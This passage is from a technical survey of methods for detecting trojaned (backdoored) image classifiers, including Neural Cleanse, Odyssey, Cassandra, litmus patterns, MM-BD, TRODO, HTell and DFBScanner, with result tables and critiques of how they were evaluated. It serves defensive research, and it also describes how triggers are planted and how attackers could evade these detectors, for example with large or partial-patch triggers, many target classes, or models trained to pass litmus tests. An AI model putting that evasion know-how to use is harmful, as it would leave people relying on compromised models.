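Suppose an attacker has trained a road-sign classifier to read any sign with a 4×4 white square in the corner as a speed limit. The square is then one way of turning every image into a speed-limit sign. A perfect search for the smallest patch that does this can't end with anything larger than 16 pixels, because the square itself is already a solution. If δₜ is the size of the smallest patch that sends images of all the other classes to class t, and |T| is the size of the planted trigger, then

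δₜ ≤ |T|.

This follows from the definition of a trigger, as long as the trigger works on nearly every image. The other half of the argument is an empirical claim about the classes nobody attacked. To turn every sign into a "no entry" sign without a trojan, a patch has to outweigh the real features of all the other signs, and that should take many more pixels. For every clean class i, the researchers therefore expect

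δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ.

Neural Cleanse describes the trojan as a shortcut. Images of different classes normally lie far apart in the space the network uses to separate them, but poisoning adds a direction along which a small change moves any image into the target class. The detector measures the smallest change needed to move images into each class, then applies the outlier rule described earlier, with its anomaly index cut-off of 2.

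### How the search works

The search uses the same stamping formula as the attacker, x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p, but now the mask m and the pattern p are unknown. For a suspected target class t, the defender looks for the m and p that minimise

ℓ(t, F(x')) + λ·|m|,

averaged over the clean images x. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t. It is close to zero when the patch works. The size |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so 20 fully covered pixels have a size of 20, and 20 half-transparent ones have a size of 10. Allowing values between 0 and 1 lets gradient descent shrink the mask gradually, which it couldn't do if each pixel were either in the patch or out of it.

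The number λ is the penalty added to the average loss for each pixel in the patch. Suppose a 16-pixel patch gives an average loss of 0.01 and a 12-pixel patch gives 0.05. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.026 and 0.062, so minimizing the total selects the larger patch. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 0.81 and 0.65, so it selects the smaller one.

For each class, the defender

1. stamps the current patch on a set of clean images and runs them through the model,
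2. uses the gradients to adjust the mask and the pattern, leaving the model's weights alone,
3. adjusts λ so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images while it shrinks, and
4. records the size of the mask when the search settles.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger with nearly the same calculation that Brown and colleagues used to find an adversarial patch. They chose a size and searched for the most effective patch, whereas Neural Cleanse requires a success rate and searches for the smallest patch. Only the comparison of patch sizes between classes is supposed to distinguish a planted patch from an ordinary weakness.

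### Results on six trojaned models

*Neural Cleanse* tests six trojaned models. It poisons four of them using the BadNets method, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, are face-recognition networks that Liu, Ma and colleagues trojaned for their own attack paper and shared. Trojan Square has a square trigger, and Trojan Watermark has one made of text and a symbol.

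| Model | Classes | Success of planted trigger | Size of planted mask | Size of reconstructed mask | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 99.9% | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB road signs | 43 | 97.4% | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.2% | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 97.0% | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.9% | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
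| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.6% | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

The last column compares the 1% of late-layer neurons that matter most to each patch. Each value is the number of neurons the two sets share divided by the number in either set.

Every trojaned model had an anomaly index above 3 and every clean counterpart was below 2, so the test classified every model correctly. But the two Trojan networks come from the same clean original, so the test covered only five distinct clean models. With no false positives among five models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The CBD researchers later measured rates of 20% to 40%, which are within that range.

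The test was less precise at identifying the target class. It flagged the right person and 23 others in the YouTube Face model, and one extra class in Trojan Square. The clean YouTube Face network had no class above the cut-off, so the poisoned training seems to have made several classes easier to reach, not just the attacker's target.

The main experiments used the training images to search for the trigger, but a buyer wouldn't have those images. The researchers repeated the experiments with half of each test set and got the same separation between trojaned and clean models. For PubFig, half the test set was only 325 photographs of 65 people, about five per person.

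Running time is a bigger obstacle. The search took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube Face network, or 5.2 hours for all classes, and a full search of one of the Trojan models could take 17 days. But the ranking of the classes settles early, and later steps mostly refine the patches. So the researchers paused after about ten rounds and kept the 100 classes with the smallest patches. They finished the search for those and for another 100 chosen at random, using the random classes to estimate the normal spread. This took 1.3 hours and gave the target class an index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full search.

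### Did the search find the planted trigger?

In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed patch was in the same corner as the planted square and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing or off-colour. In the two Trojan models, the patch differed from the planted trigger in position and appearance, and was 6 to 11 times smaller.

The repair experiments are better evidence than appearance that the reconstructed patch matches the planted one. The researchers stamped the reconstructed patch on a fifth of the images in a clean training sample, kept the correct labels and retrained each model for one pass through the sample. In the BadNets models, this cut the planted trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less, while retraining on clean images alone left it at 93% or more. Training a model to ignore the reconstructed patch also made it ignore the planted one, which suggests that both patches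 used the same mechanism.

The same comparison provides little evidence about the Trojan models, because clean images alone cut their attack success rates to 10.9% and 0%. Another experiment suggests that the reconstructed patch relies on different neurons from the planted one. When the researchers switched off the 30% of late-layer neurons in Trojan Square that responded most to the reconstructed patch, that patch worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted one still worked on 87.3%. The alarm was still correct, because the tampering probably made such a small reconstructed patch possible.

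A reconstructed patch can also be used to filter incoming images. The filter measures how strongly each image activates the neurons associated with the patch and rejects the image if the activation exceeds a threshold set on clean images. Its accuracy depends on how closely the reconstructed patch matches the original trigger. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images on each BadNets model, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan models.

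### Large triggers and several targets

The bound δₜ ≤ |T| is useless if |T| is as large as the patches needed to move every image into a clean class. *Neural Cleanse* enlarged the white square on GTSRB from 4×4 to 16×16, and detection failed once the square grew beyond 14×14, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. The paper attributes the difference to the number of classes. With more classes, the patch needed to move every image into a clean class is generally larger, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

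Detection depends on the smallest patch that works, which can be much smaller than the planted one. The Trojan Square trigger covers 7% of the image, but the reconstructed mask amounts to 0.6%. To evade detection with a large trigger, an attacker would have to make the model ignore fragments of it, perhaps by training on correctly labeled images that contain only part of the patch. TrojAI's conditional triggers depend on the same kind of training.

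Having several target classes weakens the test even before their small patches determine the median, because those patches increase the spread. In the example with ten patch sizes, the single target with a 12-pixel patch had an index of about 8. If four of the ten classes were targets with 12-pixel patches, each target's index would be about 2.6, and with five it would be 0.7.

| Model | Most target classes detected | Share of all classes |
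|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 30% |
| GTSRB | 8 | 19% |
| YouTube Face | 375 | 29% |
| PubFig | 24 | 37% |

Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers wouldn't risk planting so many trojans. On MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, this assumption depends on the attacker's caution rather than on any limit of the network, because the team could plant a working trigger for every class without affecting clean accuracy. On YouTube Face, however, the average success rate dropped once more than about 16% of the classes were targets.

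Only the outlier rule failed; the search still worked. On GTSRB, all the target classes had smaller patches than the clean classes, and the reconstructed patches looked like the planted ones. A defender with clean models for the same task could instead compare patch sizes across models, and a person looking at the patches might notice that a dozen of them are white squares.

Several triggers for one target class are less of a problem for detection, because finding any of them is enough, but they make repair harder. With nine squares in different positions on a road sign, one round of search and retraining removed only one trigger, and it took three rounds to bring the success rates of all nine below 5%.

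### Triggers for one source class

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label stop signs as speed limits but has no effect on other signs. The search over all classes requires a patch that works on more than 99% of the images, so the planted patch isn't a solution and the bound no longer holds. The patch required for the speed-limit class may then be as large as for any other class.

The search can instead be run separately for each pair of source and target classes. The researchers planted a trigger for one pair of digits, and the modified search found it. But a model with N classes has N(N − 1) pairs, which is over 1.6 million for the 1,283 people in YouTube Face. At 14.6 seconds per pair, the search would take about 278 days. *Neural Cleanse* suggests dividing the classes into groups to reduce the extra computation from a factor of N to a factor of log N, but leaves a detailed evaluation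 to later work.

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, also search every pair of source and target classes, but their statistic is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction, the largest share of the source class's images that a reconstructed pattern can send to the target class. A pattern that covered the whole image could reach 100% for any pair, so the measure is informative only for patterns of limited size. They report that it did better than two existing detectors in experiments with five datasets, five network designs and nine trigger patterns.

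They argue that a detector shouldn't assume anything about the number of source classes, because an object used as a trigger often looks natural in images from only some of them. A bird in the sky, for example, fits in landscape photographs but looks out of place under water. They also point out that an all-to-all attack is a set of attacks on separate pairs of classes. No single patch sends every image to one class in such a model, so the original Neural Cleanse search can't find a small trigger, but a search over pairs of classes can.

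Some triggers planted to misclassify a single source class can also send images from other classes to the target class when they carry the patch. Xiang and colleagues call this collateral damage. It makes the all-class search more likely to find the trigger.

The patch's position also matters. Xiang and colleagues found that when the patch was always at the bottom left in training, moving it by one row or column at test time severely weakened the attack. They therefore object to testing detectors only on patches in a fixed corner, like those used for the BadNets models in *Neural Cleanse*. A realistic attacker would fit the object to each image, for example by placing glasses on a face. Neural Cleanse uses the same mask for every image, so it can find such a trigger only if the patch also works in one fixed place.

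Harikumar and colleagues' scalable search from 2020 avoids running a separate search for each class, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of classes. It succeeded on their road-sign models with triggers that worked on all classes, but it is less clear how it would handle a trigger for one pair of classes.

### Small patches in clean classes

The last premise, that a clean class needs a large patch, is sometimes false. An ordinary VGG16 network, for example, has a natural trigger that measures 22×22. Searching by pairs of classes makes the problem worse, because a patch that only has to turn hummingbirds into juncos may need little more than a beak, and so can be much weaker than one that has to work on every bird, boat and lorry.

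The TrojAI teams faced large triggers, single-source triggers and natural patches at the same time. In response, Liu and colleagues kept the reconstruction and added their EX-RAY filter. They then used patch size only to find candidates, and based the decision on how the patch worked inside the network.

### A re-test of three detectors

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, to see how common such evidence is and how reliable it is. For each paper, they recorded the datasets, networks, attacks, measurements and assumptions about what the defender knows.

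About 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Roughly 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to evade it. About 5% reported running times. Most didn't discuss how the defence behaves on a clean model, so readers can't tell how many false alarms to expect from a detector.

The researchers then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own on 16 selected defences, using three datasets, four network designs and five attacks. They kept each method's default settings, which suits a user who doesn't know which attack to tune for but may understate how well some methods can work. When they repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, the attack success rate after the defence varied widely for more than half of the methods, so a result from a single trained model is weak evidence.

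A separate case study tested three model detectors, including Neural Cleanse. The other two were Unicorn, which extends trigger reconstruction to other kinds of trigger, and BAN, which examines the model's parameters. The detectors had to identify ten poisoned models, presumably ten for each combination of attack, network and dataset, though the paper doesn't specify this. They detected successful BadNets attacks on different networks, as well as AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial pattern as its trigger. They missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a clean-label method. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks.

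The evidence about Narcissus comes mainly from CIFAR-100. On MNIST, neither Narcissus nor AdvDoor worked well as an attack, so a detector that reported no trojan was not far wrong. Unicorn couldn't process the greyscale MNIST images without changes, and the researchers left it out of the MNIST tests.

Narcissus adds a faint pattern to the whole picture, so the failure to detect it doesn't show that trigger reconstruction misses small patches. For small patches, the case study supports the original claim on a harder dataset than most. But even ten detections out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and an experiment on poisoned models alone can't measure false positives.

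### Compressed models

People often compress a network before deploying it. Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a fixed step, which saves memory and makes the network run faster. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, and a 4-bit number has 16. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, the step is 0.01 at 8 bits and about 0.18 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.234 then becomes 0.23 at 8 bits and about 0.18 at 4 bits.

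In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether trojan detectors still work after this rounding. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, each with a 3×3 white square on 10% of the training images. They then ran Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, STRIP and Fine-Pruning at three levels of precision. Fine-Pruning is a repair method that looks for neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

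| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed |
| GTSRB | 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected |
| GTSRB | 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
| GTSRB | 4 bits | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected |

The other four methods detected nothing at any precision, so the total was 2 detections in 10 tests at full precision and none in 10 at 8 bits. Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantisation neutralises all five defences, but four of them had already failed at full precision. The only change at 8 bits was that one method lost its two detections, on two models with the same trigger. Pandey and Ye cite an earlier evaluation of four defences that also found worse performance after quantisation, so the effect may well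 be real, but this experiment can't show how large it is.

The set-up may also have caused the failures at full precision. The published protocol gives every method the model and a set of clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search training data for stamped images, and a clean set contains none. The researchers' version of STRIP flags a model if more than 5% of held-out images have entropy below the 5th percentile for clean images. If the held-out images are clean too, about 5% of them will fall below that threshold whether or not the model has a trojan.

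Even the successful search on CIFAR-10 stopped far from the best solution, possibly because it used a fixed λ of 0.01. The target class stood out with a patch size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. But the planted square covers 9 pixels, so its size is 27 even if we add up the brightness of all three colours. By the shortcut argument, the smallest patch for the target class can't be larger than that. The alarm therefore didn't depend on reconstructing the trigger.

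#### Did the rounding defeat the search?

With weights rounded to 8 bits, every CIFAR-10 class had a patch size of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye think the rounding turns the loss into a surface of flat steps, so every search ends in the same poor solution. A simpler explanation is that the software passed no gradients back from the model.

They used PyTorch, whose *Quantization* documentation states that quantised operations support only the forward pass, from input to output. Neural Cleanse needs the backward pass, which carries gradients from the output to the image. If those gradients can't reach the image, only the size penalty affects the mask. The penalty is the same for every class, so ten searches that start from the same mask would all end at the same size. The program might not stop with an error, because the penalty still has its own gradient.

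The type of quantisation also makes the flat-steps explanation less likely. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic method, which according to PyTorch converts linear layers but not convolutions, and nearly all the layers in a ResNet are convolutions. The person who asked *How could I quantize models recursively* on the PyTorch forum tried the method on a larger ResNet and found that only the last layer changed. The "8-bit" models in the study were therefore probably full-precision networks with a rounded final layer, which would explain why their accuracy didn't change. Such a small change seems unlikely to erase every difference between the classes, but a final layer that blocks gradients would, since every gradient passes through that layer first.

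The 4-bit results support the same conclusion. Rounding to 16 values distorts the weights much more than rounding to 256, yet Neural Cleanse still worked on GTSRB at 4 bits. For that test, the researchers rounded the weights but did the calculations in ordinary floating point, which keeps the gradients available. The 4-bit failure on CIFAR-10 looks more like a real effect of compression, because the model had lost 38 points of clean accuracy and at least one clean class had a smaller patch than the target class.

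It is also doubtful that the patches of size 27.9 worked. At full precision, a typical class needed a patch about ten times as large, and the 8-bit model gave almost the same results on clean and triggered images. Pandey and Ye say the shared solution satisfies the misclassification requirement but don't report its success rate.

This explanation is an inference, and it depends on the software version. *quantized backward*, a PyTorch source file, contains a function that does pass gradients back through a dynamically quantised linear layer. A simple check is to stamp the patches found at full precision on images and run those images through the 8-bit model. If the target's patch still works, the 8-bit model still has the shortcut and only the search failed.

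Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantisation, which avoids the problem whatever its cause. But this misses the trojans that *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) deals with, which pass detection at full precision and become active only when someone quantises the model. A defender who suspects such a trojan has to test the quantised model too. They can simulate its rounding in floating-point arithmetic, as PyTorch does when training models for later quantisation, so that the search still receives gradients.

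## Judging a model by its validation errors and output scores

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the patch by running a search for each class. A defender who only has to accept or reject a model can instead change all the validation images in the same way and count how many the model then gets wrong. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector based on this count, which uses one threshold on a batch of validation images and another on the rest.

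### Odyssey's two thresholds

The detector adds the same perturbation r to every image. This is a grid of small pixel changes, usually spread over the whole picture, so it doesn't have to look like the trigger. The defender

1. picks a batch of validation images and starts with r = 0,
2. finds, for each image i in the batch with r already added, the smallest further change tᵢ that would bring it to the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted label changes,
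3. scales each of those changes to length one, adds them all to r, and rescales r to a fixed length ξ,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the error rate on the batch passes ρ, or until a set number of rounds is over, and
5. adds the final r to the remaining validation images and calls the model trojaned if their error rate reaches δ.

Step 3 in symbols is

r ← r + Σᵢ tᵢ/‖tᵢ‖, then r ← ξ·r/‖r‖.

Scaling each change to length one gives every image the same influence on the direction of r. If the images need changes in different directions, these partly cancel. The fixed length ξ is necessary because a large enough perturbation would ruin any model's predictions.

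The threshold ρ only determines when to stop building r. The verdict depends on δ, so a model can fail the test even if its batch error never passes ρ. The test needs the second set of images because the batch error overstates how well r, which was fitted to the batch, works on other images.

Take an invented case with 500 validation images, 100 of them in the batch, and both thresholds at 50%:

| Model | Batch error after each round | Error on the other 400 images | Verdict |
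|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 23%, 41%, 57% | 54% | Trojaned |
| Clean | 9%, 14%, rising to 28% after the last round | 22% | Clean |
| Clean, but r fits the batch too closely | 31%, 55% | 33% | Clean |
| Clean, but easily disturbed | 30%, 52% | 51% | Trojaned |

The third model passes only because the defender tested r on new images. The fourth is a false alarm. Raising δ to 53% would clear the fourth model and still catch the trojaned one, but raising δ to 60% would miss the trojan.

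#### Why the perturbation should carry over

In a clean model, the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a dog picture may have little in common with the smallest one that changes the label of a lorry picture. A trojan makes a single pattern change the labels of many different images. If the smallest perturbations for those images partly follow that pattern, they point in similar directions, and a perturbation built from a few of the images should also change the labels of the others.

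Edraki and colleagues looked for this effect in clean and trojaned models. They collected the shortest changes for thousands of images and measured how much of their variation lay along each direction. Beyond the first few directions, the variation per direction fell faster in trojaned models, which suggests that the changes were more alike. But the first 100 directions covered 2% less of the total variation in trojaned models with a single target class than in clean models, which suggests the opposite. In trojaned models with a different target for each class, these directions covered 3% more than in clean models.

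Trojaned models may also need smaller changes to an image before they misclassify it. In round 0 of TrojAI, a preliminary set of 200 models, the average distance from an image to the nearest boundary was 5.73 in clean models and 3.44 in trojaned ones. On CIFAR-10, the gap was small, with an average of 0.918 in clean models and 0.894 in models whose trojans had one target class. When the trojans had many target classes, the average was 0.974, longer than in clean models, so short distances can't explain how the detector finds that kind of trojan.

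#### The settings and the results

Edraki and colleagues set ρ and δ to 0.5 for all their own models. The main text gives no target false positive rate as the basis for either value. They allowed 10 rounds, used 40 images per class to build r, and set ξ to 5 for greyscale images and 10 for colour images.

Their test set, Odysseus, has 3,460 models, about half of them clean. Most of the triggers cover 1–3% of the image and appear at random positions. The table shows the share of models that the detector classified correctly:

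| Dataset | Clean | One target class | A different target for each class | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.2% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 81.6% | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 99.4% | 97.8% |

With the same settings for both datasets, the detector flagged a fifth of the clean MNIST models but no clean Fashion-MNIST models, and it missed between 18% and 29% of the trojaned Fashion-MNIST models. A higher δ would probably have suited MNIST, and a lower one Fashion-MNIST. A defender can learn whether to raise or lower δ only from other models for the same task, as CBD does with its shadow models.

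On the CIFAR-10 models, Odyssey's overall accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 66.8% for Neural Cleanse, which caught only 41% of the trojaned models. Many of these trojans have a different target for each class, and Neural Cleanse isn't designed for them. Odyssey counts every wrong label as an error, so it doesn't matter which wrong label the trigger causes for each class.

### Replacing the cut-off with a trained classifier

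An error rate reduces the perturbation to one number. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, instead trained a neural network to recognise trojaned models from the perturbation itself. For each model under inspection, they divide clean images into ten batches and compute perturbations that change the labels of about 80% of the images. The network receives each perturbation as a picture, a close-up of the 50×50 region where it is strongest, and a number called the attack difficulty,

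γ = E/S,

where E is the total size of the perturbation and S the share of images whose label it changes. A perturbation of size 300 that works on 80% of images has a difficulty of 375. Trojaned models should have lower values. The network gives a probability for each of the ten batches, and the average is the model's score.

In cross-validation, Cassandra correctly classified 92.5% of the round 0 models and 92.0% of the 1,000 models in TrojAI's round 1. With only the pictures from a single perturbation per model, it classified 77.5% of the round 0 models correctly. Using ten batches raised this to 85.0%, and adding the attack difficulty raised it to 90.0%. A second type of perturbation added the remaining 2.5 points, or only five of the 200 models.

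Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, need no clean images during inspection. They train a few artificial images, the litmus patterns, together with a simple classifier that reads a model's class scores on them. If fₙ is the nth model in the training collection, cₙ records whether it is trojaned, z₁ to z_M are the patterns and h is the classifier, training minimises

Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ).

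L is the classification loss, and R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Inspecting a new model then takes at most ten ordinary predictions, or about 20 milliseconds for a road-sign network.

The researchers trained about 1,000 to 2,000 models for each experiment and tested the patterns on triggers left out of the training collection. The table gives areas under the ROC curve. For the middle column, they replaced the trained patterns with random noise but still trained the classifier.

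| Models | Ten litmus patterns | Ten random images | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| GTSRB, VGG-type network | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Kolouri and colleagues label the trigger search "Neural-Cleanse", but it is a simplified version that assumes a known trigger size and doesn't penalise the size of the mask, so its results are weak evidence about the original method.

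A classifier trained to detect trojans works best on models that resemble those it was trained on. When the training models had 7×7 triggers and the test models had 5×5 ones, the area under the ROC curve on GTSRB was 0.83. Edraki and colleagues later retrained the litmus patterns on other collections, each containing several network designs. Accuracy was 68.6% on their CIFAR-10 models and 62.5%, 56.9% and 54.0% on TrojAI rounds 0, 1 and 2, where guessing would give 50%. Their comparison omits Cassandra, which had scored higher than Odyssey on rounds 0 and 1, although three of the researchers worked on both Cassandra and Odyssey.

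Odyssey's fixed cut-off doesn't work for every model either. The TinyImageNet models that Kolouri and colleagues trained classify only 45.1% of clean images correctly. With δ at 0.5, Odyssey would flag a typical model of this kind before adding any perturbation, so the defender would need to raise δ or count only the errors caused by the perturbation r.

Kolouri and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the litmus patterns and the classifier used with them can train a trojaned model to pass the test. They also found that these evasive models still responded differently from clean ones, so a retrained classifier might catch them until the attacker adapted again.

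### The largest margin for each class

MM-BD, which Wang, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis published in 2024, starts from random noise and needs no clean images. For each class c, it uses gradient ascent to look for an input x that makes the score of that class exceed every other score by as much as possible:

maxₓ [z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x)],

where z_c(x) is the class score before softmax. A trojan can make unusually large activations possible for the target class, so its largest margin should stand out. If nine classes have margins between 20 and 26 and the tenth reaches 60, the tenth is the suspected target. Nothing in the calculation depends on the trigger being small or even being a patch.

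MM-BD, as published, uses a fixed confidence threshold. Two research groups have since tested it, with very different results. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) measured an average accuracy of 79.3% for trojans with one target class and 48.7% for all-to-all trojans. An all-to-all trojan makes every class a target, so no single margin should stand out.

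Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, found that MM-BD detected only 35.1% of trojaned models and flagged 19.4% of clean ones, even after they adjusted its threshold for each dataset and network design. Their test is stricter, since a detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class. It also includes more network designs, and the choice of design seems to matter a great deal. With eight patches on CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 88% of the trojaned EfficientNet models but 6% of the GoogLeNet ones.

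#### Suppressing a class's own features

If one road sign looks unlike all the others, a model without a trojan can become very confident about it, and the large margin may cause a false alarm. A weak trigger adds so little to its target class's margin that the class looks normal, so the test can miss the trojan.

A class-subspace method from late 2025 tries to correct both errors by suppressing the class's own features while it searches for a high score. These are the features that clean images of the class share, and the directions they span form the class subspace. When the search avoids this subspace, a clean class loses most of its score. The target class loses only the part that comes from its real images, so the trigger's contribution remains.

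In an invented example, suppressing a class's own features removes 90% of their contribution:

| Class | From its own features | From a trigger | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean class | 22 | 0 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Very distinctive clean class | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Target of a strong trigger | 20 | 15 | 35 | 17.0 |
| Target of a weak trigger | 20 | 6 | 26 | 8.0 |

Before suppression, the distinctive clean class has the highest score. After it, both target classes score higher than both clean ones. The method needs some clean images of each class to find which directions to suppress, whereas MM-BD needs none. It could also fail if the trigger resembles the target class, like the planted beak that could get past EX-RAY, because suppressing the shared features would also weaken the evidence of the trojan.

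### TRODO and images from no class

A classifier has to assign a label even to an image that belongs to none of its classes, but it should do so with low confidence. Mirzaei and colleagues' detector, TRODO, measures how easily a small perturbation makes the model confident about such images. They argue that poisoning creates "blind spots", regions where the model confidently assigns a class to images that belong to none.

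The defender makes these outside images by heavily distorting clean ones. A version called TRODO-Zero distorts TinyImageNet pictures instead, so it needs no images from the classifier's own task. For each outside image x, the defender searches for a change of length at most ε that raises the highest class probability, and records the increase:

S(x) = (highest probability after the change) − (highest probability before it).

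The model's score is the average of S over all outside images. Both settings come from a clean surrogate model that the defender trains. The limit ε is the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average confidence to 0.5.

To set the threshold, the defender converts the surrogate's values of S to −log(1 − S), fits a normal distribution to them, and chooses a value that the highest of 50 draws would exceed only 5% of the time. This is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a surrogate has ten classes and its confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so S is 0.4 and the converted value is 0.51. If 0.51 is the mean and the standard deviation is 0.2, the threshold is 1.13. A suspicious model whose confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.85 has a converted value of 1.39, so it fails the test.

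This threshold is based on how much single images vary on one clean model, but the defender compares it with an average over many images on a different model. It should reflect how much that average varies between clean models, which the defender can't estimate from one surrogate.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested eight attacks on five datasets, with 160 trojaned and 160 clean models for each dataset and type of trojan. The table shows average accuracy. "Robust" models are those also trained to resist adversarial examples.

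| Detector | One target, ordinary | One target, robust | All-to-all, ordinary | All-to-all, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 49.4% | 23.1% | 17.7% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.1% |

The figures for Neural Cleanse on all-to-all trojans are odd. Half the models are clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would get 50%. With an accuracy of 23.1%, Neural Cleanse must have flagged at least 54% of the clean models, and more if it caught any trojaned ones, unless the researchers counted accuracy in some other way. Yu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of only 15.1% for it, and even the highest rate in the CBD experiments was 40%, so its settings here may have been poor.

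TRODO's accuracy also depends on its settings and on how the trojaned models were trained. Lowering its confidence target from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced its accuracy on MNIST from 91.2% to 74.8%. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 96.8% depending on which dataset supplied the outside images. On all-to-all trojans, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 75.9% when the models were trained to evade it.

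### Two fast detectors that inspect the last layers

Two detectors from May 2026, HTell and DFBScanner, take milliseconds per model because they skip most of the network. Both come from groups led by Yinbo Yu, and both rely on the last layers having to turn the trigger's features into a high score for the target class. For a single linear layer, the score of class i is

zᵢ = wᵢᵀh + bᵢ,

where h holds the image's features and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias of the class. Training can raise the target's score by lengthening its weight vector, turning it towards the trigger's features or increasing its bias.

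#### HTell

HTell feeds random feature vectors straight into the head, the last block of the network. It usually draws each number uniformly between 0 and 1 for networks whose features are never negative, and from a normal distribution with mean zero for most others. It then usually averages the probability that the head gives each class and flags the model if the highest average exceeds τ. In a hypothetical ten-class model without a trojan, the averages might lie between 6% and 15%. If one class gets 60%, the random vectors are falling into an enlarged target region. The litmus-pattern experiments with random images relied on a similar effect, but those images had to pass through the whole network.

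Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 trojaned models to choose τ for each network design, keeping the false positive rate below 5%. On separate models, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 trojaned ones and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones (2.11%). It took 12.7 milliseconds per model on average.

#### DFBScanner

DFBScanner only reads the final layer's weights and biases and doesn't run the network at all. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, define 62 indicators for each class, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias, and how far each of these is from the other classes' values. They select the most useful indicators for each network design and average them, which gives every class a score. With s as the list of class scores and c as the average list for clean models, the statistic is the cosine similarity

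sim = (s·c) / (‖s‖‖c‖).

DFBScanner flags the model if the similarity is below the threshold λ, and names the class with the highest score as the target. The researchers used 160 clean and 864 trojaned models to choose the indicators and thresholds.

DFBScanner's abstract reports a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%, measured on a smaller selection with 210 clean models. On the full set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.22% of the trojaned models but also flagged 4.19% of the clean ones, more than four times the abstract's false positive rate. If one in 100 models on a sharing website were trojaned, only about 19% of the models DFBScanner flagged would actually be trojaned, given its full-set rates. For HTell, the share would be about 32%.

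The two papers report the same patch test on CIFAR-10, with eight patches and four target classes. DQ is an older test that uses only the average final-layer weight.

| Network | DQ | MM-BD | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 59% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 97% | 25% | 97% | 100% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 0% | 47% | 97% | 97% |

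DQ caught every trojaned GoogLeNet but no trojaned PreActResNet-18, which shows why a single property of the weights isn't enough. DFBScanner also depends on the network's design. On a small network ending in two fully connected layers, it caught only 8 of 32 patch trojans, fewer than MM-BD did. Yu and colleagues think the trojan's effect was spread over both layers, so the final one showed less of it.

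#### Copying a clean final layer

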